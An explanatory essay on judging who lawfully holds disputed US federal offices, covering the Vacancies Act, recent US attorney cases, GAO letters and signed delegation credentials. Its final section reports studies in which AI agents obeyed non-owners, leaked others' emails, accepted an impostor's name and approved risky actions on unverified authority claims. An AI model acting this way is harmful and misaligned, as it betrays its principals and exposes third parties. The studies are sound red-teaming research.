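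In May 2020, Pendley signed a succession order that put his own deputy post first in line to exercise the director's authority. An agent that accepted this newer order as proof that he held that authority would have been reasoning in a circle, because he needed the authority to sign the order.

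## What happens to orders given without authority

When someone is found to hold a post unlawfully, courts decide separately whether that person's orders count. The answer depends on the kind of act and on who carried it out. In Nevada, a judge removed Sigal Chattah from criminal cases, but the defendants still had to face trial. Eight weeks later, another judge ruled that Lindsey Halligan was not lawfully the interim US attorney in eastern Virginia, and threw out the cases against two prominent opponents of President Trump.

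### The penalty in section 3348

Under section 3348 of the Vacancies Act, as published on GovInfo, an action that performs a "function or duty" of a vacant office "shall have no force or effect" if the person who takes it is not validly acting under the Act. Nobody may ratify the action later.

This penalty is much narrower than it sounds, because section 3348 applies only to duties that the law reserves for that officer. It does not void actions that the law lets the officer delegate. Judge Park's dissent in the Second Circuit quotes the Senate committee's explanation that other officers or employees could still perform a vacant office's delegable functions. The committee wanted ordinary work to continue during a vacancy.

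Exclusive duties are different because nobody else at the agency could have performed them. If no acting official is lawfully serving, section 3348 allows only the head of the agency to perform them, according to FindLaw's copy of the statute. Without the ban on ratification, an administration could leave an ineligible person in a post for years and then have a confirmed successor approve all of that person's decisions at once.

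Lena Ortiz, the deputy director in the earlier example, has no authority to act as director on October 15, 2027. Suppose the secretary has delegated nothing to her, and she signs two documents that day. Under the agency's statute, only the director may revoke licences, but the director may delegate renewals.

| What Ortiz signs | Effect of section 3348 | Could a lawful director approve it later? |
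|---|---|---|
| A revocation | It has no force or effect | No, but the director could make a new decision, as could the secretary while the post is vacant |
| A renewal | Section 3348 does not void it | Probably, though someone it harmed might challenge it on other grounds |

Section 3348 also exempts some offices entirely, including most inspectors general and the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board. But the company that challenged the Board's acting general counsel in *SW General* won, so an agent shouldn't assume that an act is safe because section 3348 doesn't cover it.

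Even a void order can have practical effects for a long time. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that enforcement depends mainly on lawsuits by people injured by an agency's action. If nobody sues, staff may go on carrying out the order.

Section 3348 had little effect on the outcome of the recent US attorney cases. If all of a US attorney's duties can be delegated, as the government argues, the section would void almost nothing a US attorney does. It had no role in the Virginia cases, because Halligan claimed to serve under section 546. The judges there and in New York relied on more general rules about official acts.

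### Later approval and apparent authority

Where section 3348 doesn't apply, the government can try ratification, which under ordinary agency law makes an unauthorized act count as authorized from the start. This is how Alejandro Mayorkas could validate the Homeland Security bond rule. But the person ratifying an act must have had the power to authorize it when it took place, so a senior official's signature isn't always enough.

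An older rule, the de facto officer doctrine, can keep an act valid without anyone approving it. It can apply when someone appears to hold an office and acts in that role, even if a defect in the appointment comes to light later. The Supreme Court applied it in 1891 to a judge who had been standing in for a sick colleague and kept holding court after the colleague died. The doctrine protects members of the public who reasonably relied on someone who appeared to be a lawful official.

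Under the de facto officer doctrine, an AI agent could obey whoever appeared to hold an office and expect the courts to uphold most of the results, but *Ryder v. United States* (1995) sharply limited that protection. A member of the Coast Guard objected that two judges on a military appeals panel had been appointed in violation of the Appointments Clause. The Supreme Court unanimously refused to apply the doctrine and ordered a new hearing before a properly appointed panel. It reasoned that people would have little incentive to challenge doubtful appointments if the old decision stood anyway.

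*Ryder* protects people who make a timely constitutional challenge. Someone who waits too long may lose, even if another person successfully challenged the same kind of order from the same official. The de facto officer doctrine may still validate some orders from officials whose appointments violated a statute but not the Constitution.

Judge Cameron Currie, who decided the Virginia cases, left little room for that second exception. Currie reasoned that the Appointments Clause allows such an appointment without Senate confirmation only if Congress has authorized it "by Law", so an appointment that breaks the statute also violates the Clause. The government objected that exceeding a statutory power does not automatically violate the Constitution. Currie agreed in general but thought the point irrelevant to appointments. If other courts follow this reasoning, the de facto officer doctrine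 will rarely save an appointment like Halligan's from a timely challenge.

### Different remedies in three districts

The courts treated the disputed acts differently in Nevada, New York and Virginia:

| Disputed act | Who carried it out | First ruling on the official | Time between them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada indictments, from July 29, 2025 | Assistant US attorneys, with Chattah's name in the signature block | September 30, 2025 | Up to 63 days | Indictments stood; Chattah barred from these cases |
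| New York subpoenas, served August 5, 2025 | John Sarcone | January 8, 2026 | 156 days | Subpoenas quashed; Sarcone barred from these investigations |
| Virginia indictment of James Comey, September 25, 2025 | Halligan | November 24, 2025 | 60 days | Dismissed |
| Virginia indictment of Letitia James, October 9, 2025 | Halligan alone | November 24, 2025 | 46 days | Dismissed |

In Nevada, Judge Campbell found that the assistant US attorneys who signed the indictments drew their power to prosecute "not from the U.S. Attorney but from the Attorney General". Chattah's defective appointment therefore didn't affect their authority.

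The defendants had asked the Ninth Circuit to dismiss their charges, but Miller concluded that the court had no jurisdiction to consider the request at that stage, because it could decide who lawfully held the office without deciding what should happen to the indictments. The Nevada indictments have not been dismissed so far, but no appeals court has endorsed the reason for letting them stand.

In New York, the subpoenas could not be upheld on an assistant prosecutor's authority, because Sarcone was the only prosecutor they named. A federal rule lets a court quash a subpoena if complying would be "unreasonable or oppressive". The Second Circuit held that this standard covers a subpoena that a prosecutor obtains without lawful authority. The government accepted that a court may invalidate a subpoena if the person requesting it had no authority at all. Park would have upheld the subpoenas,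 reasoning that Sarcone had authority as a special attorney and that using the wrong title would not make a valid subpoena oppressive.

The Second Circuit upheld the bar on Sarcone's future involvement because the government had barely argued the point, so the ruling gives little guidance on when a court should remove an official from a case.

### Why Halligan's cases ended in dismissal

Halligan's appointment followed a dispute over whether to prosecute Comey, a former FBI director, and James, New York's attorney general. Erik Siebert had led the Virginia office since January 21, 2025, first as the Attorney General's interim appointee and then, from May 21, as the appointee of the district's judges. He resigned on September 19, after reportedly telling senior officials he had doubts about the two cases. The next day, President Trump publicly urged Attorney General Pam Bondi to act. On September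 22, Bondi named Halligan, a former White House aide who had never been a prosecutor, as interim US attorney.

In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Opinion and Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Indictment* (2025), Judge Currie dismissed the James case because Halligan had no authority as US attorney when she went before the grand jury. Currie held that the Attorney General's 120 days to fill the post with an interim appointee had run out in May, and that a new appointment could not restart them.

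That alone didn't invalidate the indictment, as the Nevada cases show. The difference was that Halligan presented the James case to the grand jury by herself and only she signed the indictment, so no authorized prosecutor took part. If the signature had been the only problem, the indictment might have survived, because courts often treat a faulty signature as a technical defect.

The government replied that a prosecutor doesn't need to be a US attorney to obtain an indictment. The rules require only an "attorney for the government", a category that includes assistants and special attorneys. This is a good argument in general, but Bondi's order of September 22 had appointed Halligan to only one position, under one statute. On October 31, three weeks after the James indictment, Bondi signed another order that made her a special attorney "as of September 22, 2025". Currie found no law that let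 the Attorney General change an appointment retroactively.

The government also argued that any mistake was harmless because the grand jury had decided for itself to indict. Currie held that the usual test for harmless mistakes didn't apply, because an unauthorized person had controlled the whole presentation to the grand jury. Prosecutors choose the witnesses and evidence, recommend the charges and advise grand jurors on the law.

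Bondi's October order also ratified Halligan's actions before the grand juries, based on a review of the proceedings. At a hearing on November 13, Currie asked how Bondi could have reviewed the Comey proceedings when the government did not yet have the complete transcript. Four days later, Bondi signed a new ratification in the James case, saying she had reviewed the whole record then available.

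Currie rejected the ratifications because Bondi could not have authorized Halligan to present the case on October 9, when Halligan was not a government attorney. Otherwise, the government could send "any private citizen off the street" into a grand jury room and approve it afterwards.

This is the most debatable part of the ruling. Bondi may well have had the power to make Halligan a special attorney for the James case on October 8, and so to authorize the presentation. The Second Circuit later suggested that a similarly narrow delegation could be lawful. Currie's answer holds only if ratification can't supply an appointment the official lacked when acting. That limit seems sensible, since the appointment rules would matter very little without it, but the Fourth Circuit, the appeals court for Virginia, could set a different one.

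Currie dismissed the cases without prejudice, so the ruling itself did not prevent new charges. The aim was to put the defendants back where they had been before the unlawful act, as the Supreme Court had done in *Ryder*. By the time the government announced its appeal in December, prosecutors had twice failed to bring new charges against James, according to CBS News' *Justice Dept. appealing decision tossing James Comey, Letitia James cases*. The deadline for new charges against Comey appeared to have passed, the ABA Journal reported.

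On appeal, the government called the problem a "paperwork mistake" that had not harmed the defendants and that Bondi had since corrected, according to Law & Crime. Naham (2026) reports in *Appeals court mentions Judge Cannon as Trump DOJ tries to revive Comey* that at the Fourth Circuit's hearing on September 15, 2026, the government's lawyer called dismissal "strong medicine" for an "error in the title". The judges also asked about a 2024 ruling that dismissed the classified-documents case against Trump because of the special counsel's appointment. Currie had relied on that ruling when choosing the remedy.

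Two of the three appeals judges seemed to agree that the improper appointment doomed the cases, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Appears Split On Reviving Comey, James Indictments*. Judges' questions at a hearing don't reliably predict the ruling, and the court had apparently not ruled by early December 2026.

### Officials who stay during an appeal

A court can rule that an official is serving unlawfully and still leave that person in place for months. One way is to grant a stay, which suspends the ruling while a higher court reviews it. Judges deciding whether to grant a stay consider how likely the appeal is to succeed and what harm granting or refusing the stay would cause. A judge who is confident that an appointment was unlawful might still grant one, to avoid leaving an office without a leader when a higher court could disagree.

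A stay doesn't make the appointment lawful. Suppose a judge rules in October that Ortiz may not act as director, then stays the ruling until an appeals court decides in March. Ortiz can keep working in the meantime, but someone who receives an order from her in December may still be able to challenge it. An AI agent that found only the October ruling would think she had to stop at once, and if it found only the stay, it might assume her orders couldn't be challenged.

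An official can also remain in charge because a ruling covers only the case before the court. The trial judge in New York barred Sarcone from the investigations behind the two subpoenas but not from running the office, so he didn't need a stay to continue his other work. When the Second Circuit ruled more than seven months later, the government said he was still the office's operative head.

The losing side may also keep using the disputed title. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that after Currie's ruling, Bondi said Halligan could continue to prosecute as a special attorney. The notice of appeal that Halligan, Blanche and colleagues (2025) filed on December 19 still described her as "United States Attorney and Special Attorney", 25 days after Currie had ruled that neither appointment was valid. Bondi later announced that Halligan would leave the post.

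### Acting before the ruling

An AI agent asked to prepare the New York subpoenas on August 5, 2025, could not have waited for a court to settle Sarcone's authority. The first ruling came five months later, and by the time the appeals court ruled, the subpoenas were already unenforceable.

The agent could still have checked that day whether anyone with separate authority was responsible for the act. In Nevada, assistant prosecutors had signed the indictments. In New York, the only prosecutor named was Sarcone, and in the James case Halligan acted alone. This check would have matched the results so far in all three cases, and it requires only the document and a record of who took part. It is still a rough guide, because the Fourth Circuit has yet to rule and no appeals court has reviewed the Nevada remedy.

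An agent would have refused to file the Nevada indictments, which the court allowed to stand, if it treated everything from an unlawfully led office as void. But if it assumed that a court would uphold official acts even when the office was unlawfully led, it could have helped Halligan obtain an indictment that a court dismissed after 46 days.

The type of act also affects how much a later ruling can repair. A court can dismiss an indictment, though by then the defendant may have spent weeks under criminal charges. If the New York Attorney General's office had handed over its documents in August instead of asking a court to quash the subpoenas, federal prosecutors could have spent months reading them before the January ruling. Ortiz's unlawful revocation may have been void from the moment she signed it, but if an agent enters it in the licensing system, the licence-holder may have to close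 that afternoon.

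## Public records, signed credentials and rival claimants

An AI agent that has to act before a court rules can use only what it can look up that day. Much is available for Senate-confirmed offices, because federal law requires agencies to report who is filling a vacancy and since when. But the records are often late, sometimes wrong, and usually missing the document on which a person's claim depends.

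### Vacancy reports

Section 3349 of the Vacancies Act requires the head of an agency to immediately report certain events and their dates to both houses of Congress and to the Comptroller General, who runs GAO. PolicyRisk's *Reporting of vacancies* lists these events: the start of a vacancy, the start of someone's acting service, a nomination, and the nomination's rejection, withdrawal or return. GAO's website has a search page for federal vacancies and another for the letters GAO sends when an acting official has stayed too long.

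These dates cover most of what a program needs to check the time limits. In the example of Lena Ortiz, deputy director of a licensing agency, an agent with the agency's reports and the Senate's calendar could work out whether she was within the limit on any given day.

Eligibility is harder to check because Section 3349 requires agencies to report an acting official's name and start date, but not why that person qualifies. The dates can still be a useful warning. A first assistant who takes over automatically normally starts on the day the office falls vacant, but a correct report on Nevada would have shown Sigal Chattah's acting service starting 192 days later. Such a gap is a reason to look for an explanation, but it doesn't prove a violation, since the President can lawfully choose an acting official months into a vacancy.

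Some temporary leaders may never appear in the reports. The Justice Department's *Inapplicability of the Federal Vacancies Reform Act's Reporting Requirements* concludes that there is no vacancy to report when a confirmed officer stays on after a fixed term under a law that allows it. Someone who runs an office under a delegation order may also be missing, because the agency can maintain that the office has no acting official, as the Interior Department did in the case of William Perry Pendley.

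In May 2026, GAO's *Department of Homeland Security* (2026) considered a similar title at the Federal Emergency Management Agency, "Senior Official Performing the Duties of the Administrator". GAO repeated the rule that if nobody is serving in accordance with the Act, the post must remain vacant and nobody may use an acting title. An agent that searched the records only for "acting" could miss officials with titles like this one.

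### Letters that arrive months late

When GAO determines that an acting official has served longer than the Act allows, it must tell congressional committees, the President and the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce. GAO's *Federal Vacancies Act Reports*, a page archived in 2008, describes the same duty. An AI agent could easily search for the letters GAO sends, but they come too late to help it decide whether to follow an order.

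GAO's *Violation of the Time Limit Imposed by the Federal Vacancies Reform Act*, letter B-338094 of October 1, 2026, concerned the head of the Institute of Education Sciences, the Education Department's research arm. Two weeks earlier, GAO had reported a violation by the Education Department's acting inspector general in letter B-338093. On the same day, GAO sent letter B-338097 about the Commerce Department's inspector general post. A 2023 GAO letter with the same title concerned the acting director of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and took even longer.

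| Office and acting official | Violation began | Violation ended | Date of letter | Days from start to letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE director, Tae Johnson | November 16, 2021 | Still continuing | February 8, 2023 | 449 |
| Institute of Education Sciences director, Matthew Soldner | November 19, 2025 | Still continuing | October 1, 2026 | 316 |
| Commerce inspector general, Duane Townsend | December 1, 2025 | A single use of the title | September 17, 2026 | 290 |
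| Education inspector general, Mark Priebe | December 7, 2025 | April 7, 2026 | September 17, 2026 | 284 |

GAO sent its letter 163 days after Priebe's violation ended. An agent that treated the absence of a letter as a sign of lawful service would have been wrong about Priebe throughout the violation.

With the right dates, a program could have calculated Soldner's deadline on its own in a few seconds, while GAO's letter took more than ten months. The dates suggest that the post was already vacant on inauguration day in January 2025. If so, the 300-day period would have ended on Saturday, November 15, but the Senate was not sitting that day. If it sat on the following Monday and Tuesday, the period ran until November 18. GAO counts the violation from November 19.

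GAO's letters are also easy to misread. GAO wrote about Priebe in September 2026, but he had become acting inspector general again on May 12, and by then a nomination was pending, so GAO found no continuing violation. An agent that blocked his instructions because the letter named him would have refused an official whose time limit was no longer a problem. A letter also does not remove anyone from a post. Soldner was still serving when GAO told the President that the service was unlawful.

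### Official pages with the wrong name

An agent looking for the head of an office would probably start with the agency's website. In 2020 the Transportation Department's site and the Federal Transit Administration's site both listed K. Jane Williams as acting administrator until about October 19, about 80 days after the permitted period ended on July 31. When GAO asked, the department replied that the listing was a mistake and that it had corrected the sites.

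The Federal Register, the government's official daily journal, is not completely reliable either. According to GAO's *Violation of the Time Limit Imposed by the Federal Vacancies Reform Act* (2025), the Justice Department published a notice there that named an acting head of its Office of Legal Policy after her time limit had expired. Townsend's title at the Commerce Department appeared in the memo that accompanied an official report. A search tool would normally rank all of these sources as highly reliable.

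In every mistake, a title stayed in use after it had legally expired. That is partly because GAO writes these letters only about people who stay too long, so we can't tell from them how often a website omits a lawful official. But an agency also has much more reason to announce a new leader promptly than to announce that a leader's authority has expired. An agent should therefore trust a website more on the first day of someone's service than on the 250th.

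The Congressional Research Service explains that a duty can probably be delegated unless a statute or regulation expressly reserves it for the absent officer. An agent can look up those reservations because statutes and regulations are public. But it may be unable to check whether anyone delegated the duty, because the agency may never have published the order. Much of what outsiders know about the orders for Chattah, Habba and Sarcone comes from the court cases that challenged them.

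An agent working inside the department might have access to these orders. It would then depend on whoever maintains the files, and that person may answer to the official whose authority is in doubt.

### What a signed delegation proves

Digital signatures could make such orders much harder to forge. The signer signs a document with a secret number called a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the document was signed with that private key and has not been altered since.

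*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) sets out a logic for chains of signed statements. A "principal" is anything that can be the source of a statement, including a person, a computer, a key or a role. One principal "speaks for" another if every statement by the first counts as a statement by the second. Under the rule for delegating authority, if A says that B speaks for A, then B does speak for A.

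Suppose that on October 15, 2027, Ortiz, as acting director, signs an order that lets Paul Chen, the head of licensing, approve renewals. Chen signs an order that passes this power to Rosa Diaz, a branch manager. Diaz then signs an instruction for an AI agent to renew a licence. In the notation below, "Renewals" is a role that stands for the director's power to renew licences.

```
Assumption:  Ortiz speaks for Renewals
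Link 1:      Ortiz says (Chen speaks for Renewals)
Link 2:      Chen says (Diaz speaks for Renewals)
Link 3:      Diaz says (renew licence 4417)
Conclusion:  Renewals says (renew licence 4417)
```

Ortiz speaks for Renewals, so her order to Chen counts as a statement by Renewals. Under the rule on handing over authority, Chen then speaks for Renewals too. By the same reasoning, Chen's order makes Diaz speak for Renewals, so Diaz's instruction counts as an exercise of the director's power.

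All three signatures verify, and Ortiz, Chen and Diaz are who they claim to be. But Ortiz's time as acting director ran out in September and the President has not yet nominated anyone, so she had no power over renewals to give Chen. The assumption in the first line is false, and the conclusion doesn't follow. Checking the signatures could not have revealed this, because whether the assumption is true depends on the Vacancies Act and the date.

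The department could replace the assumption with a signed certificate from its personnel office stating that Ortiz is acting director. The agent would then have to assume that the personnel office was right. In 2019 the Department of Homeland Security would surely have issued such a certificate to Kevin McAleenan, since it insisted that he was the lawful acting secretary.

The date of each signature can also decide whether an instruction is valid. If Ortiz had signed Chen's order on June 1, when she was lawfully acting, the order would generally have stayed in force after her own authority ended, and Diaz's October instruction might have been valid. But an ordinary signature doesn't prove when it was made. An official whose authority had lapsed could backdate a new delegation, and the signature would still verify. A separate time-stamping service can prevent this.

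South, Marro and colleagues (2025) adapt these ideas to AI agents in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*. They propose giving an agent digital credentials, called tokens. One identifies the human user, another identifies the agent, and a third records what the user has authorized the agent to do. The design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, standards that websites use to let people sign in with an account from another company. A government payment system could use such tokens to confirm that an agent works for Diaz and may approve only renewals.

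This would largely handle the identity check and help with the powers check. It would do little for the office check, because the chain begins with a logged-in user, and someone whose appointment is unlawful can also log in.

Better credentials could narrow the gap. Lampson and colleagues describe certificates that expire quickly unless an online service keeps renewing them. A department could set an acting official's credential to lapse when the Vacancies Act's time limit ends, which would avoid errors like the one that stayed on the transit agency's site for 80 days. I think it would help even more if the credential listed the statute the official relies on and the dates of the vacancy, the official's appointment as first assistant and any nominations. The agent could then check eligibility itself and report which disputed reading of the law the official's claim depends on.

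Somebody has to run the service that issues the credentials. When two people claim an office, the one whose side controls that service will have the working credential, whether or not their claim is valid.

### Two acting directors at the consumer bureau

The clearest example is the 2017 dispute over the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, in which both claimants had genuine appointment papers. Richard Cordray, the director, resigned on November 24 and made Leandra English, his chief of staff, deputy director the same day. Under the bureau's own statute, the deputy serves as acting director when the director is absent or unavailable. That evening President Trump named Mick Mulvaney, the White House budget director, as acting director under the Vacancies Act.

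On Monday, Mulvaney and English each emailed the staff as acting director. Mulvaney worked from the director's office and told employees to disregard any instructions English gave as acting director. The bureau's general counsel had already advised them to treat Mulvaney as the acting director. English was still deputy director and could email the staff, but she did not control the bureau.

The records in this case were nearly perfect, and nobody disputed who had signed the two appointments or when. English was already deputy before the vacancy began, as the appeals courts would later require of a first assistant. The Senate had confirmed Mulvaney to another post, so the President could choose him under the Vacancies Act. The only dispute was whether the bureau's statute excluded that choice.

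In *English v. Trump*, Judge Timothy Kelly of the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., denied English an emergency order on November 28, 2017, and a longer-lasting one on January 10, 2018. English resigned that July and dropped her appeal, so the appeals court never decided the question.

An agent that simply followed whoever controlled the director's office would have agreed with the court, but without a legal reason, and the same habit would have failed in New Jersey. The agent could reasonably have waited on anything that wasn't urgent, because the first ruling came only four days after Cordray left.

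### Desiree Grace and Alina Habba

The US attorney's office in New Jersey had four leaders in less than three months. Philip Sellinger, the last confirmed US attorney, left at 11:59 p.m. on January 8, 2025, according to an opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey (August 2025). His first assistant, Vikas Khanna, became acting US attorney. John Giordano became interim US attorney on March 3, according to FindLaw's copy of the opinion, and Alina Habba replaced him on March 28.

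On July 22 the district's judges used their power under section 546 to appoint Desiree Grace, then the first assistant, as US attorney, effective when Habba's 120 days ended. Attorney General Pam Bondi announced the same day that the department had removed Grace. Two days later Habba gave up the interim post and became first assistant.

Habba kept control of the office. Its prosecutors worked under her and put her name on their filings until she stepped down in December. Grace had a public order from a federal court but never ran the office under it.

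An agent could have read that court order in full without knowing whether it had taken effect, because the answer depended on a disputed reading of Section 546. The section lets a court appoint someone when an interim appointment "expires". If Habba had her own 120 days from March 28, she left just before they ran out, and the government could argue that nothing had expired. If she had only what remained of Giordano's 120 days, as a trial court held in 2025, her appointment had already expired around July 1.

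Grace's removal raises a similar problem. The Attorney General can remove an assistant US attorney, including a first assistant, but the law gives the President the power to remove a US attorney. An agent would need to know which job Grace held when the department acted and who made the decision. Bloomberg Law's *Seattle Bar Readies to Confront Trump on Next US Attorney Firing* describes Grace as a court-appointed US attorney whom Trump fired. It also reports that defence lawyers in New Jersey later sought to have indictments dismissed, arguing that she was still the lawful US attorney.

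The Third Circuit ruled that Habba was not lawfully acting, but it did not settle Grace's claim. An agent that switched its obedience from Habba to Grace on the day of that ruling would therefore have gone further than the court did.

### Fifty-four minutes in Seattle

The central issue in a 2026 dispute in Seattle was whether the President can fire a US attorney appointed by judges. Charles Neil Floyd, a former immigration judge, became interim US attorney there in the fall of 2025, and the district's judges began looking for a replacement in January, according to the ABA Journal. The Justice Department kept Floyd in charge by making him first assistant and leaving the top job open, according to FindLaw. The judges invited applications, had a bipartisan panel review them and unanimously chose Roger Rogoff, a former judge. Law & Crime notes that Section 546 lets a court-appointed US attorney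 serve "until the vacancy is filled".

Rogoff took the oath at about 8 a.m. on July 15. Fifty-four minutes later, while waiting to meet Floyd, he received an email saying he no longer had the job, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires newly appointed top Seattle prosecutor*. An agent that updated its list of officials once a day might never have recorded his appointment.

Todd Blanche, then acting Attorney General, confirmed on X that the President had fired Rogoff. His confirmation mattered because a 1979 Office of Legal Counsel opinion, on which the department relies, gives the power to remove a court-appointed US attorney to the President, not the Attorney General. An email from department staff would not have been enough without the President's decision. Straight Arrow's *Dispute over Justice Department leaders continues with latest Trump ousting* reported that, according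 to the department, Floyd had taken back leadership of the office.

Rogoff sued the following week. Fortune (2026) described the case as the first of its kind, because no other court-appointed US attorney removed by the administration was believed to have sued. On October 1, Chief Judge Stanley Bastian ordered the administration to recognise Rogoff as head of the office (Scarcella, 2026, *US judge restores court-appointed top federal prosecutor Trump fired in Seattle*). The next day, the government asked the Ninth Circuit to keep Floyd in charge during its appeal (Law360, *Trump Asks 9th Circ. To Pause Seattle US Atty Reinstatement*). The appeals court then put Bastian's order on hold (Law360, *9th Circ. Pauses Rogoff's Return As Seattle US Atty*).

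An agent that always followed the newest official document would have changed its answer three times after recognising Rogoff:

| Date in 2026 | New document | Head of the office |
|---|---|---|
| July 15, about 8 a.m. | Rogoff's oath under the judges' order | Rogoff |
| July 15, 54 minutes later | Email removing Rogoff | Floyd |
| October 1 | Bastian's order | Rogoff |
| Early October | Ninth Circuit's hold on that order | Floyd |

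The hold leaves open who was right about the firing. Seidel reports in *Federal appeals panel considers who can fire top federal prosecutors* that three Ninth Circuit judges heard nearly 90 minutes of argument later in October. The government's lawyer, Mark Freeman, relied mainly on a statute under which "each United States attorney is subject to removal by the president". He also argued that prosecutors have such power over citizens that the public must be able to blame the President for how they use it. The government warned in its written filings that Bastian's ruling would protect even a corrupt or incompetent prosecutor until the Senate confirmed a replacement.

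Bastian had relied on section 546's wording about how long a court's appointee serves, which "does not say until that person is fired by the president". He thought that a President who could fire these appointees would have no incentive to nominate someone the Senate would accept. Rogoff's lawyer, Donald Verrilli, added that nobody had forced the President to use section 546. It lets the administration install almost anyone for 120 days, and in Verrilli's view the President accepts the judges' choice afterwards in return.

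I think the government has the better argument from the text, because "each United States attorney" is hard to read as excluding some of them. Verrilli weakened his position on this point by agreeing with Judge Jay Bybee that a court-appointed US attorney has the same power and title as a confirmed one. Rogoff has the better argument from purpose, because the 120-day limit has little effect if the President can dismiss the judges' choice within the hour and put the previous leader back. The Third Circuit gave weight to a similar concern in Habba's case.

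Other judges have leaned toward the government. According to Straight Arrow, the ruling against Lindsey Halligan in Virginia had already mentioned the possibility that the President would fire someone judges had appointed. Law360's *9th Circ. Judge Hints Trump US Atty Firing OK Despite 'Chaos'* reports that a Ninth Circuit judge said at the October hearing that the firing had caused "chaos" but pointed out that the President already controls the office through the Attorney General. The panel had apparently not ruled by early December.

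The Ninth Circuit's decision will also matter to other offices. Andrew Boutros, the US attorney in Chicago, was also appointed by the local judges, after an interim term that began in April 2025. He told Seidel's newspaper that he serves at the pleasure of the President. The ruling won't bind courts in Illinois, so an agent used in both cities might have to apply different rules to two officials appointed under the same statute.

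Even if the government clearly won, an agent in Seattle might not know whom to obey. Floyd became first assistant after the vacancy arose, and the Ninth Circuit held in August that a first assistant named that late does not automatically become acting US attorney. Floyd may have a better claim than Chattah did, because Seidel reports that the President personally directed Floyd to run the office, and the President can choose a senior employee who meets the Act's conditions. If Floyd doesn't meet them and the President lawfully fired Rogoff, neither man lawfully heads the office. The assistant prosecutors could still have authority from the Attorney General to bring cases, as Judge Campbell found in Nevada.

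## Experiments on how models judge authority and law

The main documents in the Seattle dispute became public quickly, but an AI agent would still have had to work out what they meant legally. No published test seems to measure whether a model can tell who lawfully holds a disputed office. Researchers have tested three abilities the task requires: applying a statute to facts, handling people who claim authority, and refusing an unlawful order from a genuine superior.

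### Applying a statute to facts

US bankruptcy law has a rule that resembles the Vacancies Act's time limits. People who file for bankruptcy may keep certain property, and where they lived during the 730 days before filing determines which state's rules apply. *OpenExempt* (Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues, 2026) generated 9,765 problems from bankruptcy statutes, computed the correct answers with a program, and tested 13 models on them.

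Models trained to reason before answering, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were almost perfect when the person had lived in one place and only slightly worse with two. The sharpest drop came with the fourth home, when every reasoning model's score fell by at least 0.145 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the most complex problems, no model scored above 0.63 on any task. A vacancy with several temporary leaders also involves a series of dated periods, so the same weakness could appear there, though newer models may well do better.

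Servantez and colleagues also added irrelevant facts and opinions with no legal weight to some problems. The best models mostly ignored these additions on simpler tasks but scored lower because of them on the hardest one. Appointment papers contain similar statements. If an appointment was invalid, an order that calls the person the acting US attorney is only the department's opinion.

Models can also apply the wrong version of a law. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on Chinese civil judgments from the years after a new Civil Code took effect in 2021. Older statutes still governed many of these cases because the events had happened earlier. Each model answered 100 old-law and 100 new-law cases in four rounds. All nine scored above 70% when the new law applied and below 25% when the old law did.

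The models showed this bias despite knowing the law. In a separate quiz, they correctly identified whether a provision was old or new at least 88% of the time, and they did well on abstract questions about when each version applies. A reminder to consider the dates raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases from about 14% to about 49%, but raised Claude Opus 4.6's only from about 2% to between 10% and 13%. An agent with this bias might apply today's 120-day limit on interim US attorneys to an appointment from late 2006, when the statute contained no limit. It would be safer for software to select the version of the law by date before the model sees it.

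High scores can also come from memory. *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) changed the numbers in a well-known set of US tax problems, either in the cases, in the tax rules, or in both. On yes-or-no problems involving arithmetic, GPT-5 scored 98% on the originals, 85% when either the cases or the rules changed, and 73% when both did. Some of the new problems were also harder because their wrong answers missed the correct tax by only 1% to 5%. That can't explain the drop when only the rules changed, since those problems kept their original wording. On problems that asked for the exact tax, GPT-5 fell only from 80% to 74%.

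GPT-5 was much steadier when it only translated the facts into a formal language and a separate program applied the rules, scoring 95% on all four versions of the yes-or-no problems. This supports running the Vacancies Act's time limits as code. However, on questions without arithmetic, such as whether someone counts as a dependant, GPT-5 did better answering directly (90% versus 81%). Deciding who counts as a "first assistant" is more like the dependant question.

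An agent should also look up basic facts. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports on 15 models that had no search tools. Seven of the ten hardest open-ended questions required only an exact fact, such as which judge wrote a ruling or which article of a statute applied.

These tests are good evidence of whether a model can count days and follow exceptions, but weak evidence of how it would handle disputed appointments, because each problem has an accepted answer. Servantez and colleagues deliberately left out provisions that depend on subjective standards, while the dispute over deputies appointed after a vacancy is about what the statute's words mean.

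### Handling claims of authority

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six AI agents email accounts, file storage and chat channels for two weeks, and invited 20 researchers to try to make them fail. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent was supposed to serve its owner's interests, but the agents carried out most requests from other people as long as the requests didn't look harmful. Some of these requests did nothing for the owner, and one agent handed over other people's emails.

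In another trial, a researcher adopted the owner's display name. The agent spotted the impostor in the channel where the two had already been talking, but accepted the same false name in a new private channel.

Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses and did not try to estimate how often agents fail. Their agents also had few of the access controls that a government department would normally use against outsiders.

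Claims of authority can also reach an agent second-hand, through a summary or a handover note. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) asked 11 models to approve or refuse 40 risky actions that would be acceptable if actually authorized. Each action came with a note claiming that someone had authorized it.

| Model | Approval when the note marked the claim "unverified" | Approval when the note omitted that warning |
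|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9% | 98% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | over 99% |

The checking models approved actions almost as often on a bare statement of authorization as on one marked "verified". When Hu had five models compress notes for an agent's memory, they lost the meaning of the warning in 36% to 90% of cases. Telling the checking models to reject unverified claims made some of them refuse legitimate requests too. Most of Hu's models were small, so the exact rates probably don't apply to the best current systems. But the problem could easily arise in an agency. For example, a lawyer might write that the acting director's appointment is in doubt, and the agent's summary might record only that the acting director approved a payment.

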